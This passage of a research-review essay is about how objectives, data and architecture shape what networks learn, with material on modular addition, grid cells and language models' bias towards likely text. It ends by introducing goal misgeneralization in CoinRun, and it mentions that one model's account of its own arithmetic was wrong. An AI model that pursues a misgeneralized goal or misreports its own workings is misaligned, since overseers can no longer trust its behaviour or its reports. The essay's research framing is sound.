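*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) suggests how a unit's starting weights might determine which frequency comes to dominate it. The paper derives equations for how gradient descent changes the unit's weights at each frequency. The output weights at a given frequency change at a rate proportional to the square of that frequency's strength in the input weights. If one frequency starts twice as strong as another, its output weights therefore initially change four times as fast, so a small early lead could grow into dominance.

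For a modulus of 113, Morwani and colleagues' theorem predicts that a network will use all 56 frequencies, but the transformers used three to five. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the number depends on the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer that receive the numbers directly use every frequency. Networks that have another layer, or that learn their own starting representation of each number, use far fewer.

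McCracken and colleagues also proved that a few frequencies are enough. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δ × m if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where n is the modulus. For n = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 3.9. Four random frequencies therefore give at least an even chance of a lead greater than 0.4. A modulus ten times as large needs only six. McCracken and colleagues trained networks on a wide range of moduli and found that the number of frequencies did grow this slowly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus.

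This explains why a few frequencies can be enough, but it doesn't give the exact number, because δ and ρ can be chosen freely. For n = 113, for example, requiring a 90% chance raises the number from four to six.

### Whether networks use one algorithm or two

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that changing a network's architecture could change its method of addition as well as the frequencies it uses. They gave the name Clock to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, and Pizza to a second method.

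On an ordinary clock face, the Clock method adds the angles of the two numbers, while the Pizza method finds the point halfway between them, inside the circle. The pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4 on the clock. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 8, so all three are on the line through 2 and 8. Pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line, so the network can find the answer from the slice of the pizza that contains the midpoint.

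The Pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 11 and 5 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 6, although the sums are different. The formulas show the same weakness:

- Clock: cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)
- Pizza: |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one may be close together on another.

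Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on transformers with a modulus of 59. In one transformer, they fixed the attention so that it always treated both numbers equally. When they restricted this transformer to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its outputs and the Clock formula for 75%. The transformer got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three. An ordinary transformer with three circles got every sum right, and its output for the correct answer depended much less on the distance between the two numbers.

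"The Clock and the Pizza" then describes many networks trained with attention partway between fixed and ordinary. As attention became more flexible, the networks changed fairly sharply from the Pizza method to the Clock method, and wider networks changed later. The architecture gives a reason to expect this. The Clock method has to multiply coordinates, which attention makes easy, while the Pizza method needs only sums and absolute values, which units with a cut-off at zero can compute.

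McCracken and colleagues think the two methods are versions of a single, more general algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you find a number from its remainders. Several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The table for 5 + 4 is similar. The cosine is positive for the answers 1, 2 and 3 when k = 1, and for 2, 5 and 6 when k = 2, so only 2 is in both groups. On this view, each frequency narrows down the answer, whether the network uses midpoints or angles.

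This is a fair description of both methods, but it is too general to explain much about how a particular network computes anything. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) made the more specific claim that Zhong and colleagues' two kinds of network have nearly the same internal geometry, and that the Clock representation does not occur in practice.

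They started from earlier evidence that each unit in the first layer after attention, before its cut-off, adds a cosine wave in the angle a to a cosine wave in the angle b, and that each wave can have its own shift. If every unit gives both waves the same shift, the units together carry only two independent numbers, cos a + cos b and sin a + sin b, which are twice the coordinates of the Pizza midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the units carry four numbers, which give the separate positions of a and b. Neither case gives the Clock representation, in which the units would already hold the position of a + b.

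Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this on hundreds of networks and on trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock networks and the Pizza networks, two numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group of units sharing a frequency. The four-number version appeared when a network had no attention and received its two inputs side by side instead of added together. So architecture still affected the geometry, but through a different feature from the one Zhong and colleagues had identified.

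The dispute isn't completely settled, because the two groups measured different things. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues mainly measured the activity of groups of units, while Zhong and colleagues measured the outputs and how they respond to small changes in each input. In the network with fixed attention, the responses to the two inputs were 99% similar, compared with 33% in the ordinary transformer. Two networks can have the same geometry at one stage and still differ before or after it. The evidence for a single algorithm is therefore strong if "the same algorithm" means the same first-layer geometry, but weaker if it means the same computation from beginning to end.

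Many networks didn't clearly fit either description. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The test was strict, and some networks that failed it arranged the numbers along looping curves that also look like combinations of waves. These networks may be adding with cosines less tidily, but the researchers left them for later study.

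Other group operations raise a similar problem. A group is a set of things that can be combined in a way that can always be undone, such as the ways of shuffling a pack of cards. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) treated the Clock method as one case of an algorithm for any group, and Morwani and colleagues derived the patterns of weights that this algorithm would need for shuffles of up to five items. But McCracken and colleagues report that another team examined networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and found that they used a different method. So deriving the pattern of the weights may not be enough to determine what the network does with them.

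### Predicting from a hidden source

In modular addition, each pair of inputs has one right answer, but text is partly unpredictable, so the best a language model can do is give each possible next token the right probability. If the source of tokens is simple enough, a theorist can calculate what an ideal predictor would need to keep track of.

Suppose a bus company records whether each bus was on time or late, but not whether the road was clear or jammed. On a clear road, 20% of buses are late, and on a jammed road, 70% are. The road has a 10% chance of switching condition between one bus and the next. This is a hidden Markov process, in which an unseen state changes at random and affects what an observer sees.

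An ideal predictor doesn't need to remember the whole record. It needs only the probability that the road is jammed, which is called its belief state. Suppose this starts at 50% and the first bus is late. The probability that the road was jammed rises to

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.78

The road may change before the next bus, so the probability of a jam when that bus runs is 0.78 × 0.9 + 0.22 × 0.1, or about 0.72. A second late bus raises it to 0.82, and if the third is on time, it falls to 0.61. At each step, the chance that the next bus will be late is 0.2 plus half the probability of a jam.

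With two hidden states, the belief state is a single number, so all possible belief states lie on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every possible record leads to some point, and for some sources the points form an intricate pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues (2024) calculated such patterns from the source alone, then trained transformers to predict the next token and found the same geometry in the networks' internal activity.

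Unlike Morwani and colleagues, they made their prediction before looking for the pattern. The prediction follows from the data and the objective, and its only assumption about the architecture is that it can learn the task well. The calculation doesn't show where in the network the pattern will appear or how the network computes it. Finding the pattern in a network's activity also doesn't show that the network uses it.

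The architecture can make the ideal calculation hard to reach. The exact calculation goes through the record in order and rescales the probabilities after every bus, whereas an attention layer adds up information from all the earlier tokens at once. Suppose a layer added an amount for each late bus that depended only on how long ago the bus came. In the example, the most recent bus alone would raise the probability of a jam by 0.22, and the one before it by 0.18. Together they would give 0.90, when the correct answer is 0.82. More layers could correct the error, but a shallow transformer might end up with a distorted version of the ideal pattern, which a prediction based only on the data would miss.

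### Making new images from old patches

A diffusion model that perfectly minimized its training objective would only copy its training images, so this ideal model is a poor predictor of what real networks do. Kamb and Ganguli restricted the information available to the ideal model and used the result to explain how real models generate new images.

Kamb and Ganguli considered convolutional networks, which process images with small filters that slide across the picture. Such a network estimates each pixel mainly from the pixels around it (locality) and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture (translation symmetry). They calculated the best guess a model could make under these two restrictions.

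A small example shows how locality can produce new images. Suppose the training set contains two images of two pixels each, one with both pixels at brightness 2 and the other with both at 8. The input is a noisy image with brightnesses 3 and 6.5, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Judged on the whole input, the first training image is about 20 times as probable as the second. A model that uses the whole input therefore outputs about 2.3 for both pixels, which is close to a copy of the first image. If the model instead treats each pixel separately, the left pixel was almost certainly 2 and the right one almost certainly 8, so it outputs an image that was not in the training set.

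In a photograph, the model works with patches instead of single pixels. Because of translation symmetry, it can use a patch from any part of a training image in any part of a new one. Neighbouring patches in the resulting mosaic fit together, but nothing makes distant parts agree. Kamb and Ganguli compared their predictions with the outputs of trained networks given the same starting noise. They had to estimate the patch size from trained networks, but did not have to explain the individual weights. The predictions were close for purely convolutional networks trained on small images, and less accurate for networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of a picture.

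Researchers already knew that diffusion models generate new images before they had a general explanation. But predicting a particular image pixel by pixel is a much harder test than predicting an average error. Such a prediction also goes beyond what Lillicrap and Kording's argument would suggest is possible, although they might reply that it is not compact. The rule for combining patches is short, but applying it requires all the training images.

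The agreement Zhang and colleagues found between U-Nets and a transformer makes it harder to treat locality as the whole explanation, since a transformer can compare every part of the picture with every other part. One possible reason for the agreement is that distant pixels in small photographs usually carry little information about each other, so networks learn to rely on nearby ones whether or not their architecture requires it. In that case, part of what looks like an effect of the architecture would come from the data.

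*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model on modular addition, with images representing the numbers. The model showed the same delayed improvement as Nanda and colleagues' transformer and also used cosines to add. This suggests that the task strongly influences the method, since the objective and the form of the inputs were quite different from the transformer's.

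### From simple data to language

Each of these derivations needed an exact description of the data. A single formula generates every example of modular addition, the researchers chose the hidden Markov processes, and Kamb and Ganguli's calculation uses the training images directly. Nobody has a comparable description of language. Simon and colleagues, including Kamb and Karkada, acknowledge that data distributions have "defied simple characterization" even though researchers can inspect every training example.

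Even small changes to modular addition cause difficulties. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other operations on remainders have no known formula to compare a network with, so its analysis relies on general measures of how concentrated the frequencies are. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) studied sums of up to five numbers, but describes it as a challenge to give a full theoretical account of how transformers and large language models do modular addition.

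However, a theory might need only a regularity that holds for a particular group of words, rather than a complete description of language. Karkada and colleagues (2026) take this approach and argue that the geometry of some features follows from the statistics of language.

The months of the year show how this could work. Suppose that writers mention two months together more often the closer they are in the calendar. To keep the numbers simple, let the rate be 1 + 0.5 × cos(2πd/12) times the average, where d is the number of months between them. Neighbouring months then appear together 1.43 times as often as average, and months half a year apart appear together half as often as average. The cosine can be split up with an identity much like the one the addition networks use:

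cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y

A model that places each month on a circle can therefore reproduce the whole table of 144 rates from two numbers per month. This makes a circle a good arrangement for a model that has to summarise the rates compactly.

Researchers found circles of months in language models before this derivation existed, so it is another explanation after the fact. But it assumes only that the rate depends on the gap between the months, which anyone can check by counting words. Real text fits this assumption only roughly, since people mention December for reasons that have little to do with November. The derivation explains how the months are arranged, but not how the model uses the arrangement. If someone asks which month comes four months after November, the model might move around the circle, as the addition networks do, or it might have memorized the answer.

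## Inferring the components from a finished system

Morwani and colleagues started from an objective and an architecture and worked out what training would produce. Neuroscientists have to work in the opposite direction. Anatomists can trace some of the brain's architecture, but researchers have to infer its objective function and learning rule from an animal that has already evolved and learned. Even if the genome describes these components briefly, as Lillicrap and Kording hope, they may still be hard to find.

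### Objectives that share a minimum

Suppose the bus company buys a sealed program that trains its network, and the seller won't reveal the objective function. For simplicity, the network has a single weight, which is its estimate in minutes for one fixed route. The records contain three journeys of 10, 12 and 14 minutes. If the program minimises the average squared error, the weight will end at the mean, which is 12. If it minimises the average absolute error, the weight will end at the median, which is also 12. The company can't tell from the finished weight which objective the program uses.

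Watching the training may not reveal which error the system was trained to reduce. A step from 11 to 11.5 lowers both the average squared error, from 3.67 to 2.92, and the average size of the error, from 1.67 to 1.5.

Bredenberg and Savin (2023), in *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity*, make this argument about brains. They consider a layer of neurons with responses r = f(Ws), where s is the stimulus, W is the list of connection strengths and f is an S-shaped function. If some setting of W minimises one objective, infinitely many other objectives have their minimum at the same setting, so one can "masquerade" as another. The same goes for learning. A small change ΔW lowers an objective L if

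ΔW · ∇L < 0

which means only that the change points somewhat downhill. Any change that does this for one objective does it for infinitely many similar ones. Bredenberg and Savin conclude that theorists should think in terms of a family of objectives, and that choosing one member of the family reflects the theorist's preferences.

The bus company could tell its two candidate objectives apart by changing the records. If the longest journey had taken 20 minutes instead of 14, the mean would be 14 and the median would still be 12. Some pairs of objectives can't be told apart this way. For example, the average squared error and its square root reach their minimum at the same value whatever the records contain, but the company has little reason to care which of them the program uses. The difference matters when two objectives agree on the data so far but would disagree on other data.

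An apparent objective can also be a side effect of a different one. Some theorists have proposed that learning preserves the balance between excitatory and inhibitory inputs to a brain cell. According to Bredenberg and Savin, more recent theories treat this balance as a possible result of learning to predict sensory input.

Bredenberg and Savin judge a proposed objective by how much it explains and how simple it is, because a theorist could always claim that the brain's objective is to do exactly what it does. That claim would fit every observation and predict nothing. They also allow that the brain may be better described as several interacting systems whose goals only partly overlap, in which case there may be no single objective to find.

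### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons that track an animal's position. They lie in the entorhinal cortex, which is connected to the hippocampus. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell fires at points that form a pattern of equilateral triangles across the floor. The cells are grouped into modules. Within a module, the patterns have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Spacing differs between modules, and each module's spacing is usually 1.2 to 1.5 times the next smallest.

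Many neuroscientists think that animals use grid cells for path integration, keeping track of position by adding up their own movements. Several groups reported that recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, developed grid cells when trained to do path integration. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) offered a mathematical explanation in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. In a later article, Sorscher and colleagues listed as a highlight that networks trained to do path integration with nonnegative activity "develop hexagonal grid cells". If this were generally true, grid cells would be evidence that path integration is one of the brain's objectives.

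Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested the claim by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a simulated animal's starting position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, then its velocity at each moment, and had to output the animal's position. They varied the architecture, the learning rule, the random seed and the form of the output. They counted a network as successful if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for hexagonal patterns. They also concentrated on settings that had produced grid cells before, which favoured the original claim.

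Most networks learned path integration, but few had even one possible grid cell. Whether these cells appeared depended mainly on the target, the form in which a network had to output its position.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Coordinates | No grid cells |
| Bumps: each output is active around its own place | No grid cells |
| Bump minus a wider bump of equal height | No grid cells |
| Bump minus a wider bump, heights tuned to the most promising range | 1 run in 1,086 did better than the best target usually does; two runs with the same settings and other seeds failed |
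| Bump minus a wider bump of equal total ("difference of softmaxes") | Grid cells, though not with every width or seed |

The bumps are meant to represent place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in one or a few particular places. Subtracting a wider bump adds a ring of suppression around each place, but Schaeffer and colleagues say real place cells have no such ring. The areas where place cells fire also vary in size, and many cells have several. When the researchers gave the targets these properties, the networks tracked position equally well but no longer developed grid cells.

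Even the successful target produced only one module per network, and the width of the bumps determined that module's spacing. The networks therefore couldn't predict the ratios between the spacings of the brain's modules.

### Why the ring produces a grid

We can split any pattern across the arena into waves of different frequencies. For a bump of width 1, the strength of the wave with frequency k is e^(−k²/2). If we subtract a bump that is twice as wide and has the same total, the strength becomes e^(−k²/2) − e^(−2k²).

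| Wavelength, in bump widths | Bump alone | Bump minus wider bump |
|---|---|---|
| No wave (constant level) | 1 | 0 |
| 12.6 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 6.3 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 3.1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A network that must reproduce these targets with limited resources does best by representing their strongest parts. For a bump alone, the strongest part is a constant level, which has no pattern. For a bump with the ring, the strongest part is a wave about 6.5 widths long, and three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice. If the wider bump has the same height as the narrower one instead of the same total, its total on a flat floor is four times as large, and the constant level dominates again. Schaeffer and colleagues found that earlier papers had described the equal-height version but used the equal-total version in their code.

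### Replies and counter-replies

In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied that these results fit their theory, because grid cells appeared exactly when the theory predicted them. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) disputed this and ran more tests.

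| Disputed point | Sorscher and colleagues | Schaeffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the target bumps | The result is robust, as shown for widths of 11 to 13 cm | Grid cells can disappear between 8 and 20 cm, even in networks as large as those in the reply |
| Bumps without a ring | They can produce lattices with suitable settings | The new code used a different architecture and switched off half of the relevant units at random during training; with less of this, the lattices vanished but path integration still worked |
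| Nonnegative activity | It favours hexagonal lattices over square ones | It raised the scores for both, and raised those for square lattices more |

The two sides disagree about how often grid cells appear, but they agree that the target matters a lot. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that networks with no velocity input, which can't do path integration, also developed grid-like patterns when trained on targets with rings. Anyone who inferred from these patterns that such a network's objective was path integration would be wrong.

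Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that the result needs finely tuned settings is weaker, because the brain might have those settings. Their results also don't show that the brain's grid cells serve some other purpose. As they say, an objective can have several minima, and a brain may settle in a different one from an artificial network. But in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues challenged the theory's assumptions about place cells and concluded that the brain's grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

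### What path integration does explain

Most recently, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) reviewed the whole literature in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, which members of both camps read in draft. They accept the criticism of the ring-shaped targets but still think path integration is part of the brain's objective. Their main evidence is how cells align within a module. Using the ring-shaped targets without path integration produces two groups of grids with orientations 30 degrees apart, which doesn't happen in animals. Adding path integration aligns the two groups.

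A corridor with 91 positions shows why. Suppose an animal has 20 neurons to represent them. If each neuron stands for one position, the animal can distinguish only 20. If it uses arbitrary combinations of neurons, it could distinguish 2²⁰, or about a million, but it would need a separate rule for updating each combination after a step. It could instead arrange the neurons in two rings, one of 7 and one of 13, with one neuron active in each. Each step forward moves the activity one place along both rings. The two active neurons identify the position, by the Chinese remainder theorem, and the same updating rule works everywhere. Each ring is a one-dimensional version of a module.

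Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best representation under four objectives, for an animal with few neurons whose activity can't be negative.

| | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| Objective keeps rewarding separation between positions that are already easy to tell apart | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| Objective stops rewarding it once positions are well separated | Cells active in several scattered places | Several modules of aligned grid cells |

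With more neurons than positions, place cells are best in all four cases. Several aligned modules appear in only one of the four cases, so they are stronger evidence about the objective than hexagons are. This inference is limited by the list of candidates, but it narrows the family of objectives. Dorrell and Whittington also report that Schaeffer and colleagues have since trained networks that develop several aligned modules, using objectives of this last kind.

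No model of this sort yet explains everything. Some cells in the brain respond to a grid of positions only when the animal faces a particular direction, and circuit models use such cells to shift the activity as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington say that no one has reported finding this mechanism in a network trained on path integration. Standard networks seem to perform path integration with cells that respond to parallel bands, and can do so without their grid cells.

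The stronger evidence that brains use grid cells for path integration comes from experiments on animals. In one, researchers disrupted grid cells in mice while leaving other position-sensitive cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. In a published comment on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a referee for the journal eLife explained why such independent evidence is needed. Researchers can use a trained network to test what grid cells are for if they already know the brain's constraints, or to look for the constraints if they already know what grid cells are for. They can't learn both from one network, just as they couldn't work out a rectangle's length and width from its area alone.

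### Predicting brain activity

Neural regression is a widely used way to compare a network with a brain. Researchers give both the same inputs, predict each recorded neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the network's units, and test the predictions on data they held back. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a study in which path-integrating networks predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. These networks were trained on the ring-shaped targets, which produced few grid cells and only one module in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

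Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that such networks score well because their activity varies in many independent directions, which gives the regression more material for fitting any response. They measured this by

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. Four equal directions give 4. If one direction has 97% of the variation and three others have 1% each, the result is only about 1.06. Across several kinds of network, the prediction scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of this number. Other groups then found a similar relationship in monkey vision and human hearing.

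This is only a correlation, and Schaeffer and colleagues first presented it as preliminary. Brain activity may also vary in many directions, in which case a network that does the same resembles the brain in at least one real respect. But a high score isn't enough to establish a shared mechanism, since a pendulum clock and a quartz clock predict each other's readings almost perfectly even though they work differently.

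The same weakness affects models of vision. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a comparison in which very different networks had almost equal results. To choose between them, researchers would need inputs for which the networks' predictions differ, just as the bus company needed the 20-minute journey. Grid-cell researchers made progress in a similar way, by asking which objectives produce several aligned modules instead of only which networks fit the recordings.

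### Identifying a learning rule

Researchers may find it easier to identify learning rules if they can record an animal while it learns. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) tested this approach on 1,056 artificial networks whose learning rules were known. The networks had ten architectures and learned to classify images, recognise spoken words or group altered copies of the same image.

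Each network used one of four learning rules. Two of them, Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum, are ordinary versions of gradient descent. They compute each weight's gradient by sending errors backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards, which real neurons may be unable to do. The other two rules avoid this by using separate backward connections, whose weights are random and fixed in feedback alignment but change as the network learns in information alignment.

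Nayebi and colleagues saved 21 snapshots of each network during training and reduced each layer to a few statistics, such as the median weight or the overall size of the activations. They then trained a classifier on three-quarters of these histories to identify the learning rule, and tested it on the rest. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, but the best classifier rarely confused one rule with another. Its few mistakes were mostly between the two versions of gradient descent. It was only slightly less accurate on architectures it hadn't seen, but its accuracy fell more when the task was very different.

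A brain experiment would have much less data, so Nayebi and colleagues also added noise and hid most of the units. Activations were the measurement least affected by these changes. Their results suggest recording several hundred neurons repeatedly, at wide intervals over the whole course of learning. Measuring synapse strengths, the brain's equivalent of weights, would work only with very little noise. Recordings from one stage of learning were a poor guide to other stages. Earlier work had also found that averaged activity in adult monkeys viewing images was not enough to distinguish many kinds of learning rule. Observing a brain only after it has learned may therefore reveal little about its learning rule, which is much the same reason Saphra wants to see a network's checkpoints.

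The test with noise and hidden units compared only two rules, feedback alignment and information alignment, and the networks also differed in learning rate (0.001 and 0.125). The classifier may have partly detected that difference. This can't explain all of its success, because with complete data it easily separated information alignment from gradient descent with momentum, which used the same learning rate. A more serious limitation is that the classifier was trained on labelled examples of four rules. Nobody has labelled examples from brains, and if a brain used a fifth rule, the classifier would still assign it to one of the four.

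Experimenters can avoid part of this problem by controlling what the animal has to learn. With a brain-machine interface, an animal moves a cursor by changing the activity of recorded neurons, and the experimenter decides how much each neuron moves it. *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) uses simulations of this setup to distinguish supervised learning, which uses a detailed error signal, from reinforcement learning, which uses only a reward. The method predicts how activity should change under each rule and compares both predictions with the actual change between early and late trials.

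Suppose the cursor moves two units for each extra spike from neuron A and one unit for each extra spike from neuron B. Reinforcement learning should, on average, increase A's activity twice as much as B's. A supervised learner that wrongly treats B as the stronger influence would increase B's activity more than A's. In the simulations, this comparison identified the correct rule when the learner's assumptions differed enough from the neurons' real effects. If the assumptions are accurate, both rules predict the same change, and the experimenter has to choose a different interface.

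## Whether the objective tells us how a network will behave

The developers of a language model know its objective because they wrote it, whereas neuroscientists have to infer a brain's. If the objective explains a network well, knowing it should let us predict some of the network's behaviour before testing it. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues made such predictions about language models and then checked them.

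McCoy and colleagues borrowed the method from research on animals and people. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later. The scrub jay, a relative, relies much less on buried seeds, so one would expect the nutcracker to remember places better, and experiments found that it does. For a language model, McCoy and colleagues start from the training task, the training text and the architecture. They include the data, which Lillicrap and Kording left out, but not the learning rule.

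### Wrong answers that sound right

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "chanted" becomes "punagrq" and "changed" becomes "punatrq". Anyone who can decode one word can decode the other, since the rule is the same. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless predicted that language models would make more mistakes when the right answer was unlikely text.

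Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which for a given input makes the probability of each possible output proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term, the likelihood, is the probability of seeing this coded message if that output is correct. The second, the prior, is how probable the output is as text, regardless of the coded message. Suppose a model is decoding a sentence in which "chanted" is correct but "changed" would be much more common.

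| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chanted" (right) | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 31% |
| "changed" (wrong) | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 69% |

Based on the code alone, the right answer is 45 times as likely as the wrong one, but the wrong one has a prior 100 times as high, so it wins. If "chanted" had a prior of 0.01 instead, it would win with a probability of 82%. A perfect decoder would give the wrong answer a likelihood of zero, so the priors wouldn't matter. The prediction therefore depends on the model's decoding being slightly uncertain, which McCoy and colleagues think is normal for a neural network. They don't claim that the model multiplies priors by likelihoods. In the terms used earlier, this is a why-explanation of the errors, not a how-explanation.

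To test the prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made two stranger versions of each. In the first, they replaced some words with improbable ones of the same length, turning "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" In the second, they also shuffled the words. The first experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) extended them to five models.

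| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy when the answer is likely text | Accuracy when it is unlikely text |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

The mistakes also tended towards more probable text, as expected. Given a coded sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote that they "were changed". On sentences like this, where a word had been replaced with a less likely one, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more usual sentence more often than the correct one. When GPT-4 had to decode a shift of 10, which is rare online, it turned a sentence about a university professor into "To be or not to be". That also fits the argument, because a model that can barely decode a message has only the prior to rely on.

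McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, because they have seen fewer examples. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common online, and fewer than 3% right with any other shift. They further predicted that an unlikely input would matter less often than an unlikely output, because networks can usually cope with new inputs that resemble old ones. On most tasks it mattered little. The exception was recalling public figures' birthdays, because no one can work out a birthday from a name and the model needs to have seen that name and date.

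The prediction about inputs is the most impressive of the three. Many people would have predicted that language models do worse on unusual text, but fewer would have predicted that unusual inputs hurt performance less than unusual outputs, or which task would be the exception.

The results varied between models. Gemini 1.0 decoded no messages, so the probability of the answer could make no difference. Claude 3 decoded some rare shifts well, and the probability of the answer had no significant effect on how well it formed acronyms. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) mentions a rival theory that language models fail on tasks because the tasks are new to them. This could explain the trouble with rare ciphers about as well as McCoy and colleagues' argument does. It can't explain the "chanted" example, because the task stays the same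 there and only the answer changes.

McCoy and colleagues concede that objectives other than next-word prediction would also produce these effects. Any system that models the probability of text should favour likely sentences, and any system that learns from examples should do better on common tasks. Their successful predictions therefore support a family of objectives rather than next-word prediction alone, much as Bredenberg and Savin would expect. McCoy and colleagues could also predict only comparisons, such as that unlikely answers would be harder for GPT-4 than likely ones. They couldn't have derived the figures of 51% and 13%.

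### Models trained to reason

GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting text. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which it had also trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in steps before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their tests on a preview version of o1. The preview did much better than GPT-4 overall, but it was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable.

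In o1, the difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters, a much rarer task, 99.9% of the time. Because a difference can't show up when both scores are this high, McCoy and colleagues made some of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. It also used far more reasoning tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, though it got nearly all of both right.

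McCoy and colleagues see both halves of this result as support for their approach, because training on reasoning should make a model better at reasoning, and training on text should leave it with a preference for likely text. But if o1 had shown no effect of probability, they could have said that the reasoning training had outweighed the training on text. When two kinds of training push in different directions, predicting the result requires an estimate of how strong each one is, which they don't offer.

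Later evidence is less direct. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a way of writing better instructions for models on tasks including shift ciphers, and found the largest gains on uncommon shifts. The instructions may have helped by explaining how to wrap around from Z to A. The gains fit McCoy and colleagues' claim that rare tasks are harder for these models but not impossible, although GPT-4o's accuracy fell.

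*Pattern over Pixels* (2026) describes a similar error in newer models that take images as input, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. In the test pictures, one element departed from a repeated pattern. In their written reasoning, the models often mentioned the odd element and even estimated its value correctly, but their final answer followed the pattern. Models that reasoned for longer tended to make this error less often. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its own addition was wrong. The study tested repeated patterns rather than improbable sentences, so it extends McCoy and colleagues' idea without retesting it.

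### Running past the coin

McCoy and colleagues compare the models' bias towards likely text to people's taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste helped our ancestors survive when such food was scarce, but does harm where doughnuts are cheap. Evolution favoured leaving descendants, but people inherited an appetite rather than that goal. A network can likewise learn a rule that serves the objective in training but not elsewhere. This is the main objection to predicting behaviour from an objective, because several different rules may score equally well in training.

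Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with a simple video game called CoinRun. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The network controlling the character, called the agent, earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin elsewhere.

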